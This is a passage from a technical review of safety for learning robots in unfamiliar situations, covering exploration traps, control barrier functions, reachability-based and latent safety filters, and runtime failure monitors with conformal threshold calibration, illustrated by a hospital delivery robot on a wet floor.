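The researchers tested the method in nine simulated scenes, each with a stationary obstacle such as a parked car, a vending machine or a street sign. Without a response, the car hit the obstacle every time. At 20 km/h, the method avoided 71% of the collisions on average, compared with 24% for random actions. At 30 km/h, the figures were 68.8% and 25%, but these runs tested only the choice of actions because the researchers switched off the detector and triggered the response by hand. They also set the alarm threshold for each scene from obstacle-free driving, which is possible only on roads that the developers already know.

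The detector raised the alarm about 8 m from the obstacle on average. At a steady 20 km/h, a car covers 8 m in 1.4 seconds, slightly less than the 1.5 seconds that the 30 actions take. The car travels about 1.4 m during the five experimental steps. Some runs failed because the car started steering too late, even though it steered sensibly. The method did worse on curves, avoiding only 25% of the collisions at 30 km/h in one curved scene with a parked car.

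Random actions are a weak baseline, however. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, a car at 20 km/h can stop in about 2.3 m. Braking fully at the alarm might have prevented most of the collisions at that speed, but Maguire and colleagues did not test this rule. They wanted to show that reducing novelty can guide a response, and did not claim that their method was the best way to avoid obstacles.

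Moving obstacles would make the method less reliable, because it attributes each change in the error to the car's last action, even though a pedestrian's movement may have caused the change. Familiar views are also not always safe, because the error drops when the obstacle leaves the picture, even if the car has turned towards something worse that the camera does not yet show.

Later work kept the idea of returning to familiar situations but allowed more time for learning. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a walking robot knocked onto its back, a position it never met in training. The method estimates how unfamiliar the robot's state is by running part of the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much the outputs disagree. This gives a distance between 0 and 1. The robot's reward is the negative of that distance, so it rises as the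 robot gets closer to familiar states. A penalty for departing from the old policy, strongest in familiar states, keeps the robot from forgetting how to walk.

In simulation, this retraining made recovery much better. Without it, one four-legged robot that normally scored about 5,555 points scored about 1 from an unfamiliar starting position. But the robot has to practise the recovery after it gets into trouble. That could help a robot lying on its back in a field, but a car 8 m from a wall would have no time to practise.

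### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning theory, a trap is a situation from which the agent can never get back to a good outcome. Many guarantees assume there are no traps, so an agent can try everything and recover from whatever goes wrong. Without that assumption, exploration can cause harm that further learning cannot undo.

Suppose a machine has an untested button, and at each step t, from t = 2 onwards, the agent presses it with probability 1/t. The chance that the agent has not pressed the button by step n is 1/n, which shrinks to zero, so it will eventually press it. This is good if the button starts a better way of working and fatal if it starts a fire. If the agent instead presses the button with probability 1/t², there is a 50% chance that it never does. This is safer, but the agent may never find the improvement.

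Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They consider agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. They also assume, roughly, that the real environment does not offer almost perfect rewards for ever, because an agent with such rewards would have no reason to keep exploring. Under these conditions, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, at a time the theorem does not specify. This means that no agent can be sure both of learning the best behaviour everywhere by its own exploration and of staying safe. The result does not predict that a particular robot will destroy itself, because no real robot has so broad a guarantee of success.

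The proposed alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot, and in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor. This is a more modest goal than optimal behaviour, and the agent's safety depends on how safely the mentor explores.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how often such an agent needs its mentor. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Repeated small risks lower a product much more than an average. A robot that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has an average of 99.9%, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

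They assume that the agent can apply what it has learned to similar situations. Even so, they show that in general an agent must either ask for help in a constant share of rounds or accept that catastrophe is almost certain. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn in a setting without danger, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can shrink towards zero. Over a long enough period, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then comes close to the mentor's.

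These results support asking before acting in an unfamiliar situation, as long as the mentor answers in time and gives good advice. The theory assumes that the answer arrives before the agent has to move. If a person takes ten seconds to answer the delivery robot, it travels 20 m in that time unless it stops, so practical rules for asking must allow for the delay. A robot can also wrongly treat a new situation as similar to an old one, since a wet floor, for example, may look much like a polished one.

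### Learning from shocks

Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that AI systems should be "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's term for things that grow stronger from shocks, whereas robust ones only withstand them. They object to testing safety only once, before release, because the world changes and any model of it is incomplete. They want controlled exposure to rare events to continue during deployment.

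Their formal argument compares the true value V of a policy with the value V† that the robot's model gives it. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π† the one the model prefers. Suppose the model overrates π† by at least c, misjudges π* by at most ε, and rates π† at most δ above π*. Then

V(π*) − V(π†) ≥ c − (δ + ε).

In the flooded corridor, the model might assign 100 points to driving on and 97 to turning back, when their true values are 20 and 95. Here c is 80, ε is 2 and δ is 3, so the robot loses 75 points by driving on. Experience of a flood could correct this error, but more training on dry floors will not if the model keeps treating the flood as impossible.

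Jin and Lee also claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, but their theorem does not quite support this. They prove that a distorted model that leads to disaster can be constructed in any environment with at least three states and two steps. They do not prove that every trained robot has such a model. The limits of testing make it likely that many robots have some dangerous blind spot, but this is a judgement based on evidence and does not follow from the theorem.

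A larger problem for the argument is that a first shock can do irreversible harm. Suppose a robot will meet 50 new kinds of dangerous event, and each first encounter has a 2% chance of causing such harm. Even if the robot handles every repetition perfectly, its chance of avoiding irreversible harm in all 50 first encounters is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Jin and Lee accept much of this. They recommend stress tests in simulated or small-scale settings, where the system can recover from its failures, and they want to keep conventional safeguards. Read this way, their proposal is sensible, and the two-legged robot that walked on its third attempt is a good example of it. But staged shocks, like other rehearsals, don't cover events that nobody staged. In those events, the robot needs something to keep its first mistake survivable. A person who stops it in time can turn a fatal accident into a near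 miss that the next release can learn from.

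## Safety filters around a learned policy

A safety filter corrects any action that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. It can keep a first mistake survivable even when nobody is watching, and the policy can experiment and learn from its errors within that set. The filter works the same way whether or not the policy has met the situation before, so it could protect the delivery robot in a corridor unlike any in its training. But it relies on a description of the hazard and a model of how the robot moves, and either may be wrong in a new situation.

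### Choosing the closest permitted action

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, name two dominant frameworks for safety filters, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state x, which for a wheeled robot might consist of its position and speed. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter permits an action u if

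dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, provided that the model behind dh/dt is correct and at least one permitted action always exists.

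If the policy proposes the action u_π, the filter carries out the permitted action closest to it:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_π‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

An action that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

For the delivery robot, let h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the hazard, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration the robot can achieve. The fraction is the stopping distance, so h is the distance left after an emergency stop. Suppose the robot limits its braking to 1 m/s² so that its load does not shift. At 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop, so if the hazard is 3 m away, the filter computes h = 1 m.

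At a steady 2 m/s, h falls by 2 m every second. With α = 1 per second and h = 1 m, the condition allows h to fall by only 1 m per second, which requires braking at 0.5 m/s² or harder. If the policy's command would keep the robot at 2 m/s, the filter substitutes braking at exactly 0.5 m/s². If the policy is already braking at 0.8 m/s², the filter changes nothing. With α = 2 per second, the robot could hold its speed at this point, but it would have to brake harder later.

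### Which states still allow an escape

This h was easy to write down because braking was the robot's only way out. For a robot that can also steer, or an arm holding an open bag, engineers may not know where the boundary lies. Reachability analysis calculates it. The engineers supply a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is already a failure, and a model f(s, u), which gives the state that follows action u. The analysis then solves

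V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_u V(f(s, u))}.

The value V(s) of a state s is the smaller of its present margin and the best value the robot can reach next. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, every course of action leads to failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet; otherwise, at least one avoids it. For the delivery robot, the margin is distance and the best action is full braking, so V equals h.

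The calculation also gives the best escape action in each state. A simple filter leaves the policy in control while the value of the predicted next state stays above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the escape action. This filter may interfere less often than the closest-action rule, but the switch comes late and can be abrupt.

Exact solutions are practical only for simple machines. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use one to check their results for a simulated car whose state has three numbers. With 50 steps for each number, the grid has 125,000 states. An arm with seven joints needs 14 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, and at 50 steps each the grid would have about 6 × 10²³ states. Researchers therefore approximate V for such robots with reinforcement learning, but they give up the certainty of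 the exact solution.

### The same robot on a wet floor

Suppose that water reduces the delivery robot's braking to 0.5 m/s². The friction coefficient of 0.1 assumed earlier gives about this figure if the braked wheels carry half of the robot's weight. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 4 m to stop. With the hazard 3 m away, the true value of h is −1 m, but the filter still uses the dry-floor braking figure and calculates h as 1 m.

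To stop in time, the robot must start braking at least 4 m from the hazard, but at 4 m the filter still reports a margin of 2 m. If the robot starts braking at 3 m, it is still moving at 1 m/s when it reaches the hazard two seconds later. If the filter switches to braking only when its own h reaches zero, 2 m from the hazard, the robot arrives at about 1.4 m/s.

The filter's arithmetic is correct, and its guarantee holds for a robot on a dry floor. But the value of a is out of date, and the formula includes no check for this.

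### Recovery policies for robots that learn by trial

A filter is especially useful while a robot is still learning, when its policy makes many mistakes. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, describes an early example from Google, in which a real four-legged robot practised new ways of walking. Google trained a learner policy to perform the task and a separate recovery policy to make the robot stable again as soon as possible.

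The researchers defined a "safety trigger set" of states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover, such as when its body was too low or tilted too far. When the robot entered this set, the recovery policy took over. An approximate model of the robot then predicted its path, and the learner regained control only when all the predicted states were safe. The researchers adjusted the trigger set on the real robot beforehand, using random actions. They also subtracted a penalty from the learner's reward whenever it triggered a recovery, so that it would learn to stay away from the set's boundary.

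The robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. As it learned the energy-saving gait, its use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero. Balancing on two diagonally opposite legs was harder. The robot fell four times, even though its policy had already been trained on this task in simulation, and its use of the recovery policy dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The robot still improved, from one jump on two legs to as many as four.

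Four falls are a good result for a laboratory robot learning to balance on two legs, but the filter did not guarantee safety. Yang notes that the theoretical analysis does not account for uncertainty about the environment. The trigger set came from tests on one robot, and its recovery policy could work from fewer states on a slippery floor.

A robot can learn its safety boundary from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) develops two approaches. In the first, the safe set starts with states from which the robot has already completed its task. The robot may explore outside the set as long as it can probably return, and each success enlarges the set. The second uses a much larger set, based on the estimated probability of unsafe behaviour, and the robot switches from exploration to recovery at the set's edge. The first approach suits a robot that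 must avoid even one serious failure, but its safe set expands slowly. The second gives the robot more room to explore, but relies on a risk estimate that may be wrong in states the robot has not visited.

### Hazards that are hard to write as equations

Distance to an obstacle is easy to measure, but no simple formula describes when an open bag will spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the hand-written model with a learned world model. Its encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers called the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action.

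People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a small network learns to recognise failures from the latent state and supplies the margin ℓ. Reinforcement learning then approximates V and the escape policy entirely within the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn to avoid failures without causing more of them. But the recordings must already contain some failures. For an arm handling an open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets.

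A safety filter must act before failure becomes unavoidable, as a simulated test showed. An arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one run, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the other blocks began to tip and the arm could no longer save them. The failure classifier raised no alarm until step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter increased the share in which the arm lifted its target safely from 64% to 80%. A block fell in the remaining runs.

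For the test on a real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy. They taught it to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out. The filter hardly affected a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

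The most informative tests for unfamiliar situations changed the bag or the background. The filter had learned only from red Skittles bags on a wooden table. When the researchers replayed a movement known to cause spills, the filter prevented spills from green and purple bags and from a red bag on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which had different weights and came in stiffer bags. In one case it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition model still predicted the movement of a Skittles bag. The delivery robot's filter fails for the same reason on a wet floor.

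### Treating ignorance as a hazard

A world model's predictions can also be wrong because its training data is incomplete. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a small example in which a simulated car had to avoid a region that no training run had entered. When the world model predicted a path into the region, the predicted car suddenly appeared somewhere safe. A filter based on this prediction would let the car drive into the region.

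Missing data can make a filter too cautious as well as too bold. In an earlier test, Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, and the filter wrongly rejected states from which the robot could have escaped by turning right. The direction of the error is hard to predict, which is a reason to treat unreliable predictions as dangerous in themselves.

Seo and colleagues trained several small networks to predict the next latent state. Where data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree. Where data are missing, they tend to disagree, and the amount of disagreement gives an uncertainty score q. The new margin is

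ℓ′ = min{ℓ, κ(ε − q)},

where ε is the highest acceptable score and κ is a positive constant. The margin turns negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds ε. Reachability analysis then finds actions that avoid both. The robot thus keeps away from places where its predictions are unreliable, instead of merely raising an alarm once it gets there.

In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each version from 1,000 starting positions:

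| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Time under the filter's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

The new filter halved the failures compared with no filter, but it took control about five times as often as the earlier one and left more tasks unfinished. A version whose uncertainty measure did not separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

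On a real robot arm, the filter helped a person play Jenga by remote control, and it lowered the failure rate when the researchers replayed 50 movements that had toppled the tower. It still worked with a block of a new colour. When the scene looked too unfamiliar for even its escape action to be reliable, it stopped the arm so that a person could step in. However, Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance appears while it works, and a burst pipe would violate the second assumption.

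### When the physics changes

Cao and Bansal tested that weakness in a simulation close to the wet-corridor example. They trained a car's world model on 1,500 runs on a normal surface, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. The car hit an obstacle with both the original latent filter and the uncertainty-aware version. All the predicting networks had learned from the same normal surface, so their predictions agreed but were wrong, and the uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the crash.

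Their remedy is to compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. The prediction error is e = ‖z − ẑ‖, where ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the one computed from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set the radius of a region around its next prediction, up to a fixed limit, and acts on the lowest value V in that region. While the predictions are accurate, the region is small and the filter rarely interferes. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, the region grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

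Cao and Bansal also tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out, the original latent filter prevented few failures. The new method prevented many, as did the uncertainty-aware filter, which flagged the jerk as unfamiliar. The new method took about 40 ms per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters, but this was still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

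This method can correct a wrong model only after an error becomes visible, which may be too late in the hospital corridor. While the delivery robot rolls at a steady speed without slipping, its predictions may be accurate, and poor grip first shows when it brakes. If it first brakes 3 m from the hazard, the error shows too late for the robot to stop in time. A short brake test at the corridor entrance could help. Suppose the robot brakes for half a second from 6 m away and slows at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². It is then moving at 1.75 m/s, about 5.1 m from the hazard, and needs about 3.1 m to stop. Using the measured deceleration, the filter calculates the true margin of 2 m.

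The alternative is to prepare for poor grip in advance. Seo and Bajcsy trained their filter against an opponent that picks the worst next state from those that are plausible under the world model. They tested it on a simulated arm sliding a block of unknown mass, friction and bounciness onto another. One policy failed in 54% of runs without a filter and equally often with an ordinary latent filter, which averages over possible outcomes. With the new filter, failures fell to 19% and successes rose from 44% to 73%. On a real arm, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

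The opponent's choices need limits, because when it could choose states unlike any in the training data, the filter became so cautious that the arm never completed the task, and the arm still failed in 43% of runs. With sensible limits, the method protects against hidden variations in physics like those in the training runs, but not against larger changes.

The delivery robot could follow the same principle by assuming that it can brake at only 0.5 m/s² on every floor. It would be safe on the wet floor but slower than necessary on dry floors. With 2 m of free space ahead, its top speed would fall from 2 m/s to about 1.4 m/s. If soap in the water reduced braking to 0.3 m/s², the robot could again be unable to stop in time.

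### Which new situations a filter covers

A filter works best in a new scene when its existing model still holds. If an overturned trolley blocks a dry corridor, the delivery robot's policy may not have been trained on anything like it, but the sensors can still measure the distance and the brakes still work as expected. The filter can then prevent a collision whatever action the policy proposes. The green and purple sweet bags were a similar case. Even here, the strength of the guarantee depends on the method. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety in robot manipulation, describes latent filters as indispensable but empirical safeguards, without strict analytic guarantees.

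A failed sensor can mislead a filter even if the filter's model is perfect. If a reflection makes a hazard at 3 m appear to be 5 m away, the delivery robot's filter calculates a 3 m margin on a dry floor instead of 1 m. Late data have a similar effect. In one part of the tomato experiment, Cao and Bansal delayed the observations by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second. Their method still prevented many failures, twice as many as the best of the other filters. The delivery robot travels 1.3 m in two-thirds of a second, which is more than the whole margin in the braking example.

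Sensors can also work perfectly and still miss what matters, as when a wet floor looks like a polished one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) quantifies this problem by grouping recorded movements whose latent states the filter cannot distinguish. If 30% of the safe movements fall into groups that also contain unsafe ones, a filter that blocks every recorded unsafe movement must also block at least that 30%. Training the filter better cannot lower this figure, so the robot needs an encoder that keeps the missing information or an additional sensor, such as one that measures wheel slip.

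A hazard that nobody listed is the hardest case, because a filter with a correct model and good sensors may still guard against the wrong thing. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the list easier to extend. While the robot is in use, someone can give the filter an image of an outcome to avoid, and the filter treats states that resemble the image closely enough as failures. This adds a new rule without retraining the filter, but someone still has to recognise the danger and supply the image. The filter also learned from images in the world model's training data, so it may not work for an outcome unlike any of them.

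In the flooded corridor, the robot itself is the unlisted hazard. When it stands still, its stopping distance is zero, so h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter therefore classifies every parked position as safe, including one in the path of the patients' beds.

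## Detecting unfamiliar situations and coming failures

A runtime monitor can detect some hazards that a safety filter misses, because it does not need them listed in advance. Most monitors compare the robot's surroundings or behaviour with earlier runs and raise an alarm when the difference is large.

A monitor consists of an input, a score, a threshold and an alarm. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one for a robot arm that picks up a peg, opens a small door and puts the peg in place. The input is the latest camera image and the arm's progress through the movement. Progress matters because an open door may be a fault at one stage and normal at another. A person has labelled some earlier images as safe (0) or risky (1), and a statistical model uses them to estimate the risk μ of the new image and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. The score is r = μ + σ,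 limited to the range 0 to 1. If r exceeds the threshold of 0.5, the alarm pauses the arm and prompts a person to label the scene.

The uncertainty term σ matters because μ falls back to 0, the value for "safe", when an image resembles none of the labelled ones. In an invented example, a familiar safe scene has μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.10, so r is 0.15. A hand that the model has never seen has μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.70, so r is 0.72 and the arm pauses. Without σ, the hand would have a lower score than the safe scene.

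### What the score measures

Some scores, such as the reconstruction error in Maguire's emergency method, measure how unusual an observation is. A common alternative is random network distillation. Engineers give one network g random weights and never train it. They then train a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation o is ‖f(o) − g(o)‖, which is small for familiar observations and tends to be larger for others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this score in a monitor called FIPER. FIPER applies the score to the policy's compressed version of the camera image, so that it responds mainly to changes that could affect the policy.

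Other scores measure whether the policy's actions are consistent. Many current policies are random, so the same image can produce a different sequence of actions each time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which samples many sequences at each decision. It compares them with those from the previous decision over the period that both cover. The two sets differ if, for example, the robot was going to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later is going to pass it on the right. The score is the running total of these differences, D₁ + D₂ + … + D_t.

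FIPER also measures how uncertain the actions are at a single moment. It uses entropy, which stays low if the actions form a few tight clusters, even if those clusters are far apart. Measuring spread would be misleading, because a robot that could equally well pick up the left cup or the right one has widely spread actions, even though both are fine. FIPER raises an alarm only if the observation score and the action score, each added up over a recent window, both exceed their thresholds.

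A third approach compares two copies of the policy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Policies of this type turn random noise into an action in ten small steps, with the network supplying a velocity at each step. The score is the squared difference between the two copies' velocities, weighted by s/(1 − s), where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, so disagreement late in the process counts more. As with the networks in Seo and colleagues' filter, disagreement suggests missing data. If the training data show that both cups are acceptable, the copies should agree that they are.

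A monitor can also check whether actions have their usual consequences. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a model on successful demonstrations to learn which images normally follow a few earlier images and the next four commands. Their monitor gives a high score when the image that actually follows is unlikely.

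That check comes after the robot has moved. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to make it beforehand. One network rates the risk of failure in the current image, and another predicts how the first would represent the scene after the proposed actions. The monitor then rates the predicted scene as well. Unlike the earlier monitors in this group, ReAP has to learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. Knowing the proposed actions clearly helps. When Liu and colleagues retrained the predictor with all actions set to zero, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

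Liu and colleagues trained ReAP using only whether each run had succeeded, and they assumed that the risk rose steadily during a failed run. Some other detectors learn from labels that mark an entire failed run as failure, including the normal behaviour at its start. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that such labels make a detector less accurate, so they had people mark the moment when the robot first clearly departed from its task. To save labour, they did this only for the small set of training runs about which their detector was least certain. The detector reads a VLA's internal signals and scores each action before the robot carries it out.

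Some failing robots behave quite consistently, for example by stalling or by placing an object in the wrong spot. For these cases, Sentinel adds a vision-language model that classifies the run as normal or failing. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. In a simulated box-closing task, it wrongly flagged every successful run when it received only a single image, but only 9% of them when it received video. The model in that test, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs immediate help.

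### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold by conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs. The robot completes N runs, and the engineers take the highest score from each. They sort these peaks from lowest to highest and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the peak in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. During later runs, any score above the threshold raises an alarm.

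Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs per task and α = 0.05. This gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. With 18 runs, k would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19. There would be only 18 peaks, so the threshold would have to be infinite and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

The formula works because, if a new successful run takes place under the same conditions as the 19 calibration runs, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is the highest, and so causes a false alarm, is 1/20, or 5%. With 18 calibration runs the chance would be 1/19, or 5.3%, just over the limit. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs.

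The 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have collected, and their actual set may lead to a higher rate of false alarms. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 calibration runs stay below the level that 10% of successful runs exceed. If that happens, the threshold is too low, and more than 10% of later successful runs will cause false alarms.

Calibrating the monitor on successful runs does not guarantee that it will detect failures. If its score were a random number, the monitor would still keep false alarms to 5%, but it would miss about 95% of failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failed runs. Those failures would have to resemble future ones, which is hard to ensure for a robot in an unfamiliar situation.

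The limit on false alarms also holds only while conditions match those of the calibration runs. If a hospital installs new lighting, the monitor might raise an alarm on every delivery, even if the policy still works well.

Some thresholds vary during a run because normal scores rise and fall. For FIPER's main results, Römer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each step that only a small share of successful runs exceeds, but this does not limit false alarms over a whole run. If a run had ten independent steps, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of successful runs would trigger at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real scores change more gradually, so the effect is smaller, but FIPER still flagged 35% of successful runs while detecting 91% of failures.

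With a threshold designed to limit false alarms over the whole run, FIPER raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs and detected 72% of failures. Even 16% exceeds the researchers' limits of 1 to 10%. The tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also used the same runs to train part of the monitor and calibrate it, although the proof requires separate runs.

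### What the monitors detected

The following results come from different robots, tasks and kinds of failure, so they do not show which monitor is best. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published averages.

| Monitor | Robot and task | Failures detected | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, Agia | Real mobile robot pushing a chair into place | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s after the start |
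| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | Three simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| Velocity disagreement, Römer and colleagues | Simulated pushing and tabletop tasks, and a real arm handling bowls and a drawer | about 63% | 19% | about 40% of the run |
| FoMo-FD, Huang and colleagues | Surgical research robot, two simulated and two real tasks | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began |
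| FailureSpot, Ma and colleagues | Simulated arm, ten long tabletop tasks | No single rate | No single rate | Before the average start of failure, at the best setting |
| ReAP, Liu and colleagues | Simulated arms, four combinations of policy and task set | about 78% | about 18% | about 24% of the run, for detected failures |

Sentinel's perfect detection rate comes from only ten failures. A monitor that catches 74% of failures would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. Agia also calibrated it on ten successful runs, which is too few for a 5% guarantee. The two detectors complemented each other, since the action comparison caught eight failures by itself, the vision-language model caught nine, and together they caught all ten. In simulated tests where most failures were stalling or similar, the action comparison caught 44%, and the two together caught 93%.

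Huang and colleagues' surgical tests used artificial tissue and included 320 failed runs. The monitor detected 95.6% of the failures, the figure in the table, with a camera on the robot's wrist, but only 46.2%, with no false alarms, when it used a fixed camera overlooking the workspace. The researchers had caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for example by opening the gripper. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself. The 87.8% is probably the better guide to how the monitor would perform in use.

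In these tests, Huang and colleagues also ran several kinds of score on the same recordings, so the results can be compared directly. The better of two scores for unusual observations detected 61.9% of failures with the wrist camera, at the same 2.5% false-alarm rate. Two action scores detected 29.4% and 32.2%. A vision-language model detected 17.8% and flagged 16.2% of the successes. It was a small model with no training for the task, so its result is weak evidence about larger ones.

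FailureSpot instead reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is guessing. On tasks that were not in its training data, one version of the detector reached 90.5% for the VLA π0 but only 63.0% for OpenVLA. In identifying which whole runs had failed, it reached 50.3% for OpenVLA, about the same as guessing. A detector that reads a policy's internal signals may therefore work well for one policy and poorly for another.

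In tests on a real robot, ReAP also achieved balanced accuracies of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The researchers recorded the alarms but did not let them affect the robot, so the tests do not show how many failures the alarms would have prevented.

### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

If staff hang decorations in the hospital corridor, the delivery robot's camera images will be unlike its training data. A detector that scores how unusual the images are may then raise an alarm, even though the robot can carry on as before. In Agia's simulated box-closing test, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but three detectors of this kind flagged every one of those successes. Sentinel's action comparison flagged 7% of them and detected 99% of the failures.

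The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to place a ring over a post while the researchers made its arm drift sideways. Two observation scores and two action scores each missed all 20 failures. Their own monitor detected all 20 using the wrist camera, as did a version that did not use the robot's commands. The drift was apparently detectable from the sequence of images but not from any single image.

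Comparing copies of a policy can miss failures in a similar way, because copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as the predicting networks did on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch. For example, the two copies of the delivery robot's policy might both choose full speed on a wet floor that looks polished. Römer and colleagues give a related warning about their velocity score, that some scenes may look simple but be hard for the policy because of complicated physical contact.

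Combining scores reduces one kind of error but increases the other. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, which avoids many false alarms from harmless novelty. But a policy that consistently chooses wrong actions then causes no alarm, however strange the scene. With a constant threshold, requiring both scores to be high detected 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successes. Raising an alarm when either score was high increased these figures to 93% and 57%. Römer and colleagues suggest the either-score rule where a failure could endanger people.

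Most of these monitors also define failure as failure at the robot's task, which may be the wrong standard in an emergency. A vision-language model that tracks progress towards the delivery might report a failure if the delivery robot pulled over to let the beds pass, but raise no alarm if the robot pushed through the evacuation and delivered the linen on time.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useless if it comes too late for anyone or anything to prevent the harm. Suppose the delivery robot's camera can first detect the water when the beds are 6 m away. The robot is moving at 2 m/s and needs 4 m to stop on the wet floor, so it must start braking within 2 m, or one second. That second has to cover both the monitor's delay and the response. If the monitor takes half a second, half a second remains for the response. If the robot waited 14 seconds for a vision-language model, it would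 travel 28 m.

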